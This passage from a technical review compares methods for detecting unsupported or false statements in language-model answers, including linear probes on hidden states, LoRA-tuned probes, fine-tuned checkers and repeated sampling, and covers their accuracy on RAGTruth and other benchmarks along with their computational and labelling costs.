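*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) contributes a much more realistic test, using answers that language models wrote in the ordinary way and that people then checked. Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that probes a model that did not write the response, but O'Neill and colleagues had done so the year before.

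The answers come from RAGTruth, whose human labels mark unsupported passages, not false ones. Six models wrote the responses, all of them from 2023. The tasks are answering questions, summarising articles and turning structured data into prose. A response counts as hallucinated if it has at least one marked passage. The probe works as follows:

1. Join the source passages, the question and the response into one text.
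2. Run the observer over the text once and read one layer just past the middle.
3. Average the hidden states of the response's tokens, ignoring those of the source and question.
4. Rescale each number in the average to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training set.
5. Reduce the result to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the responses vary most.
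6. Apply logistic regression.

Step 3 discards little, because the source and question have the same hidden states whatever response follows them. Steps 4 to 6 also collapse into an ordinary linear probe. With h as the average from step 3, μ the training means, S a diagonal matrix of standard deviations, and W the 512 directions,

σ(w · Wᵀ S⁻¹(h − μ) + b) = σ(u · h + c)

where u = S⁻¹Ww and c = b − u · μ. The extra steps affect only how training finds u.

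In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, averaging the hidden states over the response gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 for the four observers, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-last token. A single late token may contain little information about an unsupported detail near the start.

Reducing the number of dimensions to 512 prevented overfitting. Without the reduction, one probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.80 on the test set. A stronger L2 penalty worked slightly better, with test scores of 0.886 to 0.900, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the reduction. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that penalty strength matters more than classifier design. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the reduction because it needs no tuning.

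### Compared with fine-tuned checkers

The obvious alternatives to the probe are models fine-tuned to compare a text with its source. Rathmayr and colleagues ran two of them on the same 2,700 test responses. LettuceDetect was trained on the same RAGTruth annotations as the probe and marks individual passages, while MiniCheck outputs a single label for whether the source supports the text.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
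|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen2.5-3B directly | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect (large version) | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect and the 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The probe ranks responses better than LettuceDetect but makes worse yes-or-no decisions at the default threshold. Combining the two works best, partly because they do well on different kinds of text. The 14B probe has a higher AUROC on summaries (0.838 against 0.746), while LettuceDetect is slightly ahead on text written from structured data (0.897 against 0.880).

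The F1 of 0.820 is slightly inflated because Rathmayr and colleagues used the test set to choose the weights for the average. Equal weights give 0.804. RAG-HAT, another fine-tuned system, has a published F1 of 0.839, so fine-tuning can still outperform the probe on this task.

Probing also did much better than asking the same model whether the response contained anything unsupported. The gap was at least 0.166 AUROC for all four observers, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.418 when asked, below chance. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt and did not tune it, so better prompting would probably narrow the gap.

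### Does it matter who wrote the answer?

One probe, trained once, judged all six writers. The table gives AUROCs with Qwen2.5-14B as the observer.

| Writer | Responses with unsupported text | LettuceDetect | Probe | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
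| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Average over writers | | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All responses pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The probe works on text from the two closed models, but less well. The test includes only 42 hallucinated responses from GPT-4, so the probe's scores for that model are imprecise. LUMINA, an earlier method that uses model internals, has a published AUROC of 0.857 on these two models, compared with an average of 0.818 for the probe. At the default threshold, the probe's F1 on them is only about 0.40, so anyone checking a model that rarely makes errors would have to set a new threshold.

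Every writer in the table also appears in the training data. To simulate a new writer, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe with each writer left out in turn. In the strictest version, which also kept the test prompts out of training, the AUROC fell by only 0.003 on average and by no more than 0.018 for any writer. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't need examples from the model it will judge, though the evidence is weaker for today's models, which make fewer and possibly subtler errors than those of 2023.

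The pooled scores are higher than the averages because error rates differ so much between groups. A detector that scored each response only by its writer's error rate would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.72. Scoring by the task's error rate instead would give about 0.73, since that rate ranges from 17.8% to 64.3%. Averaging the 14B probe's AUROC over tasks instead of pooling lowers it from 0.894 to 0.859. The lower figure is fairer, although error rates still differ between writers within each task.

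Given these numbers, another of Rathmayr and colleagues' results is puzzling. Probes that read the end of the prompt, before the response begins, scored only 0.52. They had no information about the quality of the response, but they should have been able to detect the task.

### Finding where an error begins

The Grounding Probe gives one score per response. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests whether an observer can find the exact token where an unsupported passage starts. It compares Mistral-7B's hidden states with those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size, on Mistral's own answers from RAGTruth.

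Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens begin an error, so the study uses the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector would score 0.005, the share of tokens that begin an error. The best classifier scored 0.242 with the small observer's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's own. Three of the five classifiers scored higher with the observer's hidden states.

The study concludes that self-detection is not the upper limit but calls its evidence preliminary. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the result rests on 57 tokens and one random seed. The study also selected its layers by a rule that did no better than random choice in a later check. In that check, on SmolLM2's own answers, switching to random layers raised one classifier's score from 0.330 to 0.380. This change is more than twice the gap between observer and writer, so different layers could easily reverse their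 order. It is safer to conclude that the small observer did about as well as the writer.

### Why two studies of RAGTruth disagree

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a study mainly about flaws in popular test sets, reports that hidden-state detectors don't work on RAGTruth. With Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.46 and the DRIFT difference probe 0.47. The paper reports that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

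The paper's results table contradicts this. It lists a score of 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for Activation Variance, which samples ten answers and trains a linear probe on how much each number in the hidden states varies between them. The table also lists 0.57 for a method that, according to the text, can't run on RAGTruth. If the 0.78 is correct, at least one method works on this data.

The two studies differ in several ways:

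| | Rathmayr and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 15,090 | About 400 |
| Test responses | 2,700 | About 100 |
| Numbers the classifier reads | 512 | 49,164 (DRIFT difference probe) |
| Precision of the model's weights | 16-bit | 4-bit |
| Input | Source passages, question and response | Prompt and response |
| AUROC | 0.894 pooled, 0.859 averaged over tasks | 0.47 |

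The small test size could explain the spread among the low scores, including PRISM's 0.39. With 100 responses, about 30% of them in one class, a detector no better than chance would have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in roughly 95% of tests. Chance can't explain why a probe with a true AUROC of 0.86 would score 0.47, and it probably doesn't explain the 0.78 either.

A shortage of training data probably lowered the RAGTruth score, but it seems unlikely to have removed the signal completely. In Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments, a probe with thousands of inputs overfit easily even with 15,090 examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had far fewer examples and far more inputs, and they report that their RAGTruth results were still unstable with all 400 examples. However, they tuned the L2 penalty, and the same probe reached 0.91 on another test set of the same size.

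Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained a probe at one numerical precision and used it at another, which lowered its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 4-bit weights throughout, so their probes should not have this mismatch. Rounding the weights is also an unlikely explanation, because Aiersilan's probes worked well on 4-bit models.

Differences in error rates between tasks inflate the pooled 0.894 by only about 0.035 relative to the average over tasks, which is too little to explain a gap of nearly 0.4.

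The difference in prompts and labels is the least certain and could be the most important. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the input only as the prompt plus the response, which leaves unclear whether it included the passages an observer would need to check the answer. They also describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but its labels belong to particular responses from six older models, none of which is Llama-3.3-70B. Their description doesn't establish whether they ran the probe on those responses or on new ones from Llama. If they used the original responses, this was an observer test like Rathmayr and colleagues'. If they used new ones, the labels would be for different text, and we would expect scores near chance.

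Earlier results also suggest that the problem lies in the set-up. Rathmayr and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which SAPLMA scored 0.803 on RAGTruth responses from Llama models, compared with 0.46 in PARALLAX. Neither paper ran the other's procedure, so the cause of the difference remains unproven. But the larger test by Rathmayr and colleagues and the contradictions within PARALLAX make its near-chance scores weak evidence that hidden-state probes cannot detect hallucinations in RAGTruth.

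## Is a frozen model as accurate as a fine-tuned one?

A fair comparison needs a frozen and a fine-tuned detector with the same base model and training data, and few published comparisons meet that condition. For example, the Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect were trained on the same RAGTruth annotations but use different base models, so we can't attribute the difference in their scores to fine-tuning.

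Developers can fine-tune either the detector or the model that answers. To fine-tune the detector, they train adapters inside a model so that its hidden states reveal errors more clearly. They usually fine-tune the answering model to make it better at its task, which changes the text that the detector has to check. Most of the evidence is about fine-tuning the detector.

### An early case for fine-tuning

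*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared three detectors trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 existing datasets. It used six models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, and a chat version of each.

| Detector | What it reads | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The frozen model's last layer | A small neural network |
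| LoRA | The adapted model's last layer | The same network, plus LoRA adapters |
| LoRA with a prompt | The adapted model's probabilities for "i" (no) and "ii" (yes) when asked if the answer is correct | LoRA adapters |

The test questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked one of the given options. For the open-ended version, the researchers removed the options and the model wrote its own answer, which GPT-3.5 Turbo graded against the correct option.

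On multiple choice, the probe beat methods that need no training, such as asking the model how confident it is. On open-ended questions, the frozen features were not enough, and good performance required adapters. LoRA with a prompt was also less sensitive to format. Even when trained on multiple choice, it did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended questions.

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 labels beat the simpler methods and worked almost as well as fine-tuning on all 20,000. Adding more labels helped less after about 5,000.

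This comparison probably understates the accuracy of frozen models, because the probe used only the last layer. Lee and colleagues later found that the last layer scored 0.034 lower on average than the best one. Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, vectors that separate models produce to summarise the meaning of a text. These classifiers did about as well as the probe, although the embeddings contain nothing about the answering model's internal state. The probe may therefore have picked up little beyond the subject and wording of each question and answer.

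### Linear and LoRA probes on the same answers

Obeso and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. For each model, they trained a linear probe and a LoRA probe on the same labelled answers (about 25,000 for each of the two main models). Both probes end in the same kind of weighted sum at the same layer, but the LoRA probe also adds adapters to all the layers before that point. The labels mark factual errors, and recall is measured at a 10% false positive rate.

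| Test set | Model | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Recall, linear | Recall, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 58.4% | 68.0% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 76.5% | 90.6% |
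| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8% | 64.8% |

LoRA has the higher AUROC in every row, typically by 0.03 to 0.05. The exception to that range is MATH with the 70B model, where the gain is only 0.011 and LoRA catches fewer errors than the linear probe at the 10% limit. Neither probe was trained on mathematics.

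If 100 of 1,000 details in long answers from the 70B model are wrong, LoRA detects about 72 of the errors and the linear probe about 65, with 90 false alarms each. About 44% of LoRA's warnings are correct, only slightly more than the linear probe's 42%.

The gain from LoRA was similar with less training data. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three other models on 2,000 long answers each. On LongFact, LoRA outscored the linear probe by 0.053 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.056 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.042 for Mistral-Small-24B. But each long answer contains dozens of labelled details, so even 2,000 answers provide roughly 100,000 labels.

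Part of the gap may come from the probes reading such a late layer. This lets LoRA adapt nearly all the model's layers, but the linear probe might have scored higher on a layer nearer the middle.

Fine-tuning does not help with every design. Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA to train models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination. This worked only marginally better than asking without training, which had given AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. They chose the wording of the question before training, and they suggest that it might work better to tune the wording and the model together, or to include written reasoning in the training examples. It's unclear why the approach did so badly here, since Kapoor and colleagues' best detector also used a yes-or-no prompt. Judging one sentence inside a long answer may be harder than judging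 one short answer.

### What LoRA does to the model's answers

LoRA adapters that are active during generation can change what the model writes, and training them only to detect errors does not penalize changes that make the text worse.

Obeso and colleagues measured how much adapting Llama-3.1-8B harmed it. They had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's answers with the original's on a set of difficult prompts, and calculated how often the adapted model won. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. They also tested both models on MMLU.

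To limit the damage, they added a penalty to the training loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_KL

L_probe rewards good detection. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities q have moved from the original's probabilities p:

KL = Σ_v q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and L_KL averages the result over the positions in the text. L_KL is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. For example, if the original model gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" 0.5 each and the adapted model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.19.

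They also tried the ordinary language-modelling loss as the penalty. It rewards the adapted model for predicting the training text well, which is a less direct way of keeping it close to the original.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
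| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a KL penalty, the adapters make the model much worse at its main task. The resulting divergence of 0.105 is equivalent to shifting an even choice between two words to about 72–28 at every position. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, the equivalent shift is only to about 55–45, the MMLU score recovers, and the AUROC falls by 0.004.

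The 52.8% win rate doesn't show that the adapters improved the answers, because these win rates evidently vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to quality. At λ = 0.9999, training does almost nothing except keep the model close to the original, so the win rate should be near 50%, but it was 46.3%.

The LoRA scores in the main comparison come from the version with a language-modelling penalty of 0.01, whose win rate is only 34.4%. Anyone running the adapters during generation should expect the KL version's slightly lower score.

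Some changes in the text may be useful. When asked to name a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. An adapted version also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. Obeso and colleagues call such examples anecdotal, and saw this caution only when the penalty was weak and the probe read the last layer.

Running a separate fine-tuned copy in a second pass over the finished text avoids the side effects. It would also allow training without a penalty, but judging by the table, that would raise AUROC by only about 0.004.

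A penalty can even improve detection. Kapoor and colleagues used a similar one, which raised the average AUROC of their fine-tuned detectors from 0.702 to 0.716. It had a much larger effect on calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy, which fell from 29.9% to 10.8%. The penalty may have stopped the adapters from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

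### With a few dozen labels, LoRA loses its lead

Park and colleagues compared TSV, their single added vector, with LoRA and with LoReFT, which trains small edits to the hidden states. All three used the same procedure and the same data, which consisted of unlabelled answers plus 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA or 64 for TriviaQA.

| Model | Method | Trained numbers | TruthfulQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, AUROC |
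|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TSV | 4,000 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| | LoReFT | 32,000 | 0.775 | 0.760 |
| | LoRA | 3.4 million | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TSV | 3,600 | 0.873 | 0.798 |
| | LoReFT | 28,000 | 0.815 | 0.793 |
| | LoRA | 2.5 million | 0.859 | 0.760 |

TSV has the highest score in every column. Its leads of 0.6 and 1.4 points over LoRA on TruthfulQA could easily be due to chance, because the test has only about 200 questions. Its leads of 2.0 and 3.8 points on TriviaQA are more convincing, because that test is about twelve times larger.

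With 32 labels, LoRA's millions of trained values can fit the examples in many ways that don't generalize to new answers, while a single vector has fewer ways to overfit. But the number of trained values can't be the whole explanation, since LoReFT trains about a hundred times fewer than LoRA and still scores lower on three of the four tests.

The comparison may also favour TSV, because Park and colleagues designed the training procedure for it. The procedure scores answers by their closeness to two prototypes, whereas LoRA is normally trained with an ordinary classifier on top. Park and colleagues also did not test LoRA with all the labels, so their results don't show how many labels LoRA would need to outperform TSV.

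These results support the claim that a very small change to the model's computation can work as well as LoRA when labels are scarce. They provide little evidence about how a plain linear probe would compare.

### Learned prompts as a middle course

Mrykhin and Malykh compared an ordinary linear probe with their prompt embedding probe (PEP), a linear probe trained together with a few extra input vectors. They tested both on three sizes of Qwen3, using questions similar to those in the training set. The tests cover factual errors (TriviaQA), wrong answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and wrong choices on medical exam questions (MedQA). Each cell gives the AUROC of the linear probe, then that of PEP.

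| Test set | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.755 → 0.868 |
| GSM8K | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.704 → 0.783 |
| MedQA | 0.514 → 0.519 | 0.700 → 0.734 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

PEP clearly beats the linear probe in eight of the nine cases. The exception is MedQA with the smallest model, where both are close to chance. The average gain is 0.064, which is more than LoRA adds in Obeso and colleagues' tests. But we can't rank PEP against LoRA, because Mrykhin and Malykh did not test LoRA and the two studies used different models and questions.

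The extra vectors usually worked best at the start of the input. Each token takes information only from earlier ones, so vectors at the start can influence every later hidden state, including those for the question and answer. In the six cases where this placement worked best, the median number of vectors was five.

In eight of the nine cases, a version of PEP that read the end of the question, before the model had answered, beat the linear probe that read the finished answer. This is surprising, and it suggests that the linear probe is a weak baseline.

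One possible cause is the penalty on the probe's weights. Mrykhin and Malykh used the same penalty strength throughout, while Lee and colleagues gained about 0.02 just by strengthening theirs. Larger models have longer hidden states, which give a linear probe more room to overfit. This might explain part of why the average gain in the table rises from 0.03 for the smallest model to 0.10 for the largest.

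The gain did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar tests. With Gemma-3-12B, the researchers trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third:

| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe | PEP |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

PEP improves detection on TriviaQA and worsens it on GSM8K, and neither detector does well on any of the three datasets. The extra vectors seem to adapt the model to a particular kind of question and answer more than to errors in general.

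### Fine-tuning the model that answers

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own subject before using it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* whether this makes the model's remaining errors easier to detect. They fine-tuned three models on short question-answering tasks, using LoRA and two variants, and trained new linear probes for each fine-tuned model.

The table gives AUROCs before and after fine-tuning with LoRA. TriviaQA and NQ-Open test factual knowledge, and SQuAD tests answers taken from a supplied passage.

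| Test set | Model | Linear probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.815 → 0.853 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.856 → 0.865 | 0.832 → 0.869 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.787 → 0.879 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.701 → 0.741 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.767 → 0.772 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.775 → 0.728 | 0.705 → 0.768 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 → 0.769 | 0.715 → 0.805 |
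| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.736 → 0.741 | 0.667 → 0.753 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.781 → 0.745 | 0.683 → 0.744 |

After fine-tuning, semantic entropy and a score based on the probability of the whole answer both improve in all nine cases. The probes improve on TriviaQA, get worse on NQ-Open, and have mixed results on SQuAD. The two LoRA variants show the same pattern. The probe beats semantic entropy in six of the nine cases before fine-tuning but in only two afterwards. A developer who fine-tunes the answering model should therefore repeat any earlier comparison of detectors.

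Fine-tuning with LoRA and its variants did not make the models much more accurate, raising the share of correct answers by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Full fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues tried in one configuration per case, also improved semantic entropy every time, by 5 to 14 points, but they did not train probes on those models.

Their explanation is that a fine-tuned model answers in a more uniform style. If one sampled answer is a bare name and another is a long sentence with extra details, a program that compares meanings may put them in different groups even though they agree. Uniform answers would reduce this false disagreement.

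To test this explanation, Hu and colleagues gave the original Llama model examples of short answers in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the answers became shorter but their lengths were no more uniform, and semantic entropy performed slightly worse. On SQuAD, the lengths became more uniform, and semantic entropy's score rose from 0.715 to 0.767. These results fit the explanation, but length is only a rough measure of style and the test used only one model.

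A linear probe processes one answer at a time, so it can benefit less from consistency between answers. The uniform style also can't explain why the probes got worse on NQ-Open. Hu and colleagues leave the change in the hidden states as an open question.

### Training answers and detection together

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, fine-tune the answering model and the detector in the same run. They attach a small neural network to the model's middle layer and train it together with LoRA adapters to minimise

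L = L_text + L_detection

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the answer, and L_detection is the loss for predicting whether each token is hallucinated. Training adjusts the adapters to reduce both losses, so the model learns to write answers and to separate supported from unsupported tokens in its hidden states.

In this study, a hallucination is output that the supplied text does not support. The questions concern Wikipedia facts dated after 23 May 2024, which the models used to build the dataset could not have learned in training. Half of the prompts include the passage with the answer. The other half include only similar passages, so the correct response to those prompts is to decline to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the unsupported tokens.

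For Llama-2-7B, joint training raised the middle-layer AUROC from 0.789 to 0.896 for separating hallucinated from supported tokens. Ridder and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the reference answers alone did not improve the separation. This agrees with the mixed probe results for ordinary fine-tuning. Making a model better at a task does not reliably make its errors easier to detect from its hidden states.

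Joint training also improved the answers. The share of Llama-2-7B's responses with a hallucination fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, compared with 43.8% after training on the reference answers alone. Much of the drop came from declining more often when the passage lacked the answer. The jointly trained model declined 45% of the prompts, close to the correct 50%, while the original declined 23%. The model trained only on reference answers declined 67%, so it refused many questions it could have answered. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B, a newer model, was already low and fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

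Combining detection with writing answers makes detection slightly less accurate. With Qwen3-4B, the joint version had an AUROC of 0.927. Training for detection alone raised it to 0.931, and also moving the detector to the final layer raised it to 0.937, but those two versions can't write answers.

Ridder and colleagues also compared RAGognizer with the LoRA probe from Obeso and colleagues, using one score per response. RAGognizer had the higher average AUROC over four test sets, 0.864 against 0.831. Most of this lead comes from the test set that matches RAGognizer's training data, and without that set the averages are 0.835 and 0.831. The LoRA probe also ran on a different model and was trained on factual errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether joint training is the better method.

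They did not check whether joint training harmed the model's other abilities. It may have, since LoRA without a penalty lowered MMLU scores, but L_text should give some protection because it acts much like the language-modelling penalty.

### When fine-tuning is more accurate

The best evidence for fine-tuning the detector comes from probes trained on thousands of long answers, each with dozens of labelled details. In those experiments, LoRA raises the AUROC of a linear probe by about 0.04, and at a 10% false positive rate it catches 8 to 9 more of every 100 errors on LongFact. With only a few dozen labelled answers, TSV does at least as well as LoRA. LoRA probably becomes more accurate than TSV well before 20,000 labels, since Kapoor and colleagues got most of the benefit of fine-tuning from 1,000. However, none of these studies compares LoRA with both TSV and a linear probe as the number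 of labels grows.

Fine-tuning seems to have an advantage on open-ended text, and the main evidence is the contrast Kapoor and colleagues found between written answers and multiple choice. But answer length alone doesn't seem to matter much, because LoRA's gain on short TriviaQA answers was about as large as its gain on long ones.

The case for fine-tuning is also strongest when the detector's training data resembles the text it will check. LoRA kept its lead on medical answers, where the subject was new but the type of error and the kind of labels were the same. Mathematics was a bigger change, and there the lead held for the 8B model but nearly disappeared for the 70B model.

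Even the 0.04 is probably an upper estimate of what fine-tuning adds over a well-built frozen detector, because the linear probes in these comparisons read a fixed late layer. Other researchers have gained 0.01 to 0.03 on short answers by choosing or combining layers and tokens more carefully. Before fine-tuning, a developer with a linear probe could try a different layer and a stronger penalty, neither of which changes the model.

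## What does each approach cost to build, run and act on?

A linear probe takes almost no computation to run. Most of the work is in labelling its training answers and, later, dealing with its false alarms. Repeated sampling needs no training labels, but checking an answer with ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating it.

### Operations for one answer

A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. When a model with 8 billion weights writes a 300-token answer, that makes

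2 × 8 billion × 300 = 4.8 trillion operations.

Ten more samples of the same length take another 48 trillion. A linear probe that reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at every token takes

2 × 4,096 × 300 ≈ 2.5 million operations,

or about a two-millionth of the cost of writing the answer. (The rule ignores the prompt and the work of combining information across tokens, which matter more for long texts.)

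LoRA adapters with 3.4 million trained parameters increase computation by about 2 billion operations, or 0.04%, if they run while the model generates its answer. Running the adapted model over the finished answer instead prevents the adapters from changing the text, but adds 4.8 trillion operations.

A separate checker or observer always needs an extra pass, and the amount of computation depends on the checker's size and the length of the text. For a 1,000-token source document and a 300-token answer, an 8-billion-weight observer performs about 21 trillion operations, while LettuceDetect, with 395 million weights, performs about 1 trillion. The delay is shorter than one would expect from these counts, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one at a time.

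TSV needs a second pass too, since Park and colleagues add their vector only after the model has finished writing. Training only 4,000 numbers, compared with 3.4 million for LoRA, therefore mainly saves storage (about 8 kilobytes per detector instead of 7 megabytes) rather than computation when the detector runs.

The 48 trillion operations for repeated sampling don't include comparing the answers. Kapoor and colleagues note that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and semantic entropy checks each pair in both directions, so it needs as many as 90 judgments from a second model.

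Sampling takes even more compute for long answers. Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations for every detail they scored, each up to twice as long as the detail itself. The median detail in Llama-3.1-8B's answers was five tokens long, so scoring it took up to 100 extra tokens, or 1.6 trillion operations. Checking three such details can take as much compute as generating the whole 300-token answer.

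### Measured running costs

Salehmohamed and colleagues timed their five classifiers on 50 answers from Llama-2-7B. The model took 4.33 seconds on average to write an answer, and scoring it took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, or 0.03% to 0.15% of that time. They did not time the model without saving its hidden states, so we can't tell how much of the 4.33 seconds, if any, came from saving them.

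Saving the hidden states from all 32 layers and 96 tokens takes 24 megabytes per answer, or about 360 gigabytes for a dataset of 15,000 answers. A linear probe that uses one layer at one token needs only about 120 megabytes for the same dataset.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of its router's detector below 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token. That figure looks slightly too low. For a 7-billion-weight model, 0.1% of that computation is about 14 million operations, enough to run a detector with 7 million weights on a single vector. The paper's detectors have between 3 and 37 million weights, and the version in the main experiments processes every token of the question. For an ordinary short question, though, even the larger versions use less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate a whole 300-token answer.

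Han and colleagues' claim probes used up to 100 times fewer operations than a method that samples ten answers and links the claims they share, with similar AUROCs. Sampling ten answers can account for only about a factor of ten, so much of the remaining difference presumably comes from processing the claims in every sample. The claim probes still need far more computation than a probe that reads hidden states while the model writes its answer. If the reworded claims add up to the length of the answer, processing them doubles the computation, not counting the helper model that splits the text.

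### Labels and training

Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 per long answer to have Claude find and check the details. Labelling the 22,000 long answers in their training data for five models therefore cost roughly $15,400. Training the LoRA probe for Llama-3.1-8B on the full dataset took less than two hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Even at a high price of $10 an hour, that training would cost less than $20.

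Kapoor and colleagues report a much longer training time, "1-3 GPU days with 4" older GPUs. This could mean one to three days on all four, or one to three days of GPU time in total, which would be 6 to 18 hours per run. Their 10,000 training steps went through the 20,000 graded answers about 16 times, which may explain some of the difference. A linear probe takes less compute to train than either, because the language model processes each answer only once and training then uses the saved hidden states.

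Labels are the main expense when a developer has to buy thousands of them for long answers. They cost much less if the questions come with reference answers or the detector needs few examples. TSV used 132 to 164 labelled answers, including those for validation, which one person could check in a few hours. Han and colleagues used web searches to label claims and paid about $6.60 per 1,000, two-thirds of which was for the searches. At that price, labelling their training sets of roughly 1,500 to 4,500 claims would cost $10 to $30. Obeso and colleagues have released their labelled answers, so a developer with a similar task may not have to buy any.

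Training a probe saves money if a service would otherwise run the Claude process on more than 8,000 answers. That process takes about 45 seconds and costs $0.70 per answer. Using it to label 8,000 long answers for training cost about $5,600 for each of the two main models. The probe's checks are less accurate than Claude's, since it only learns to approximate Claude's labels.

Sampling takes longer to become more expensive. At 4.33 seconds per answer and an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, ten extra samples cost 3.6 cents per question, so $5,600 would pay for about 155,000 questions. A busy server handles many requests at once, which would lower the cost per question and raise the break-even point.

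### Access and upkeep

A probe needs the model's hidden states, so customers can't use one on a closed model. A developer also has to refit the probe when the answering model changes, because the new model may store information along different directions and its hidden states may have a different length (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, 3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B). Salehmohamed and colleagues warn that their probes may not work on another model unless developers repeat the labelling and extraction. But a developer can often reuse the old labelled answers, as with Mistral-Small-24B, and recompute only the hidden states.

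The table assumes an answering model with 8 billion weights and a 300-token answer. The last row applies the recall rates that Obeso and colleagues measured on LongFact to 1,000 details, 50 of them wrong. It uses a threshold that flags 95 of the 950 correct details. The table uses semantic entropy as its example of repeated sampling.

| | Linear probe | LoRA in the answering model | Separate fine-tuned checker | Repeated sampling |
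|---|---|---|---|---|
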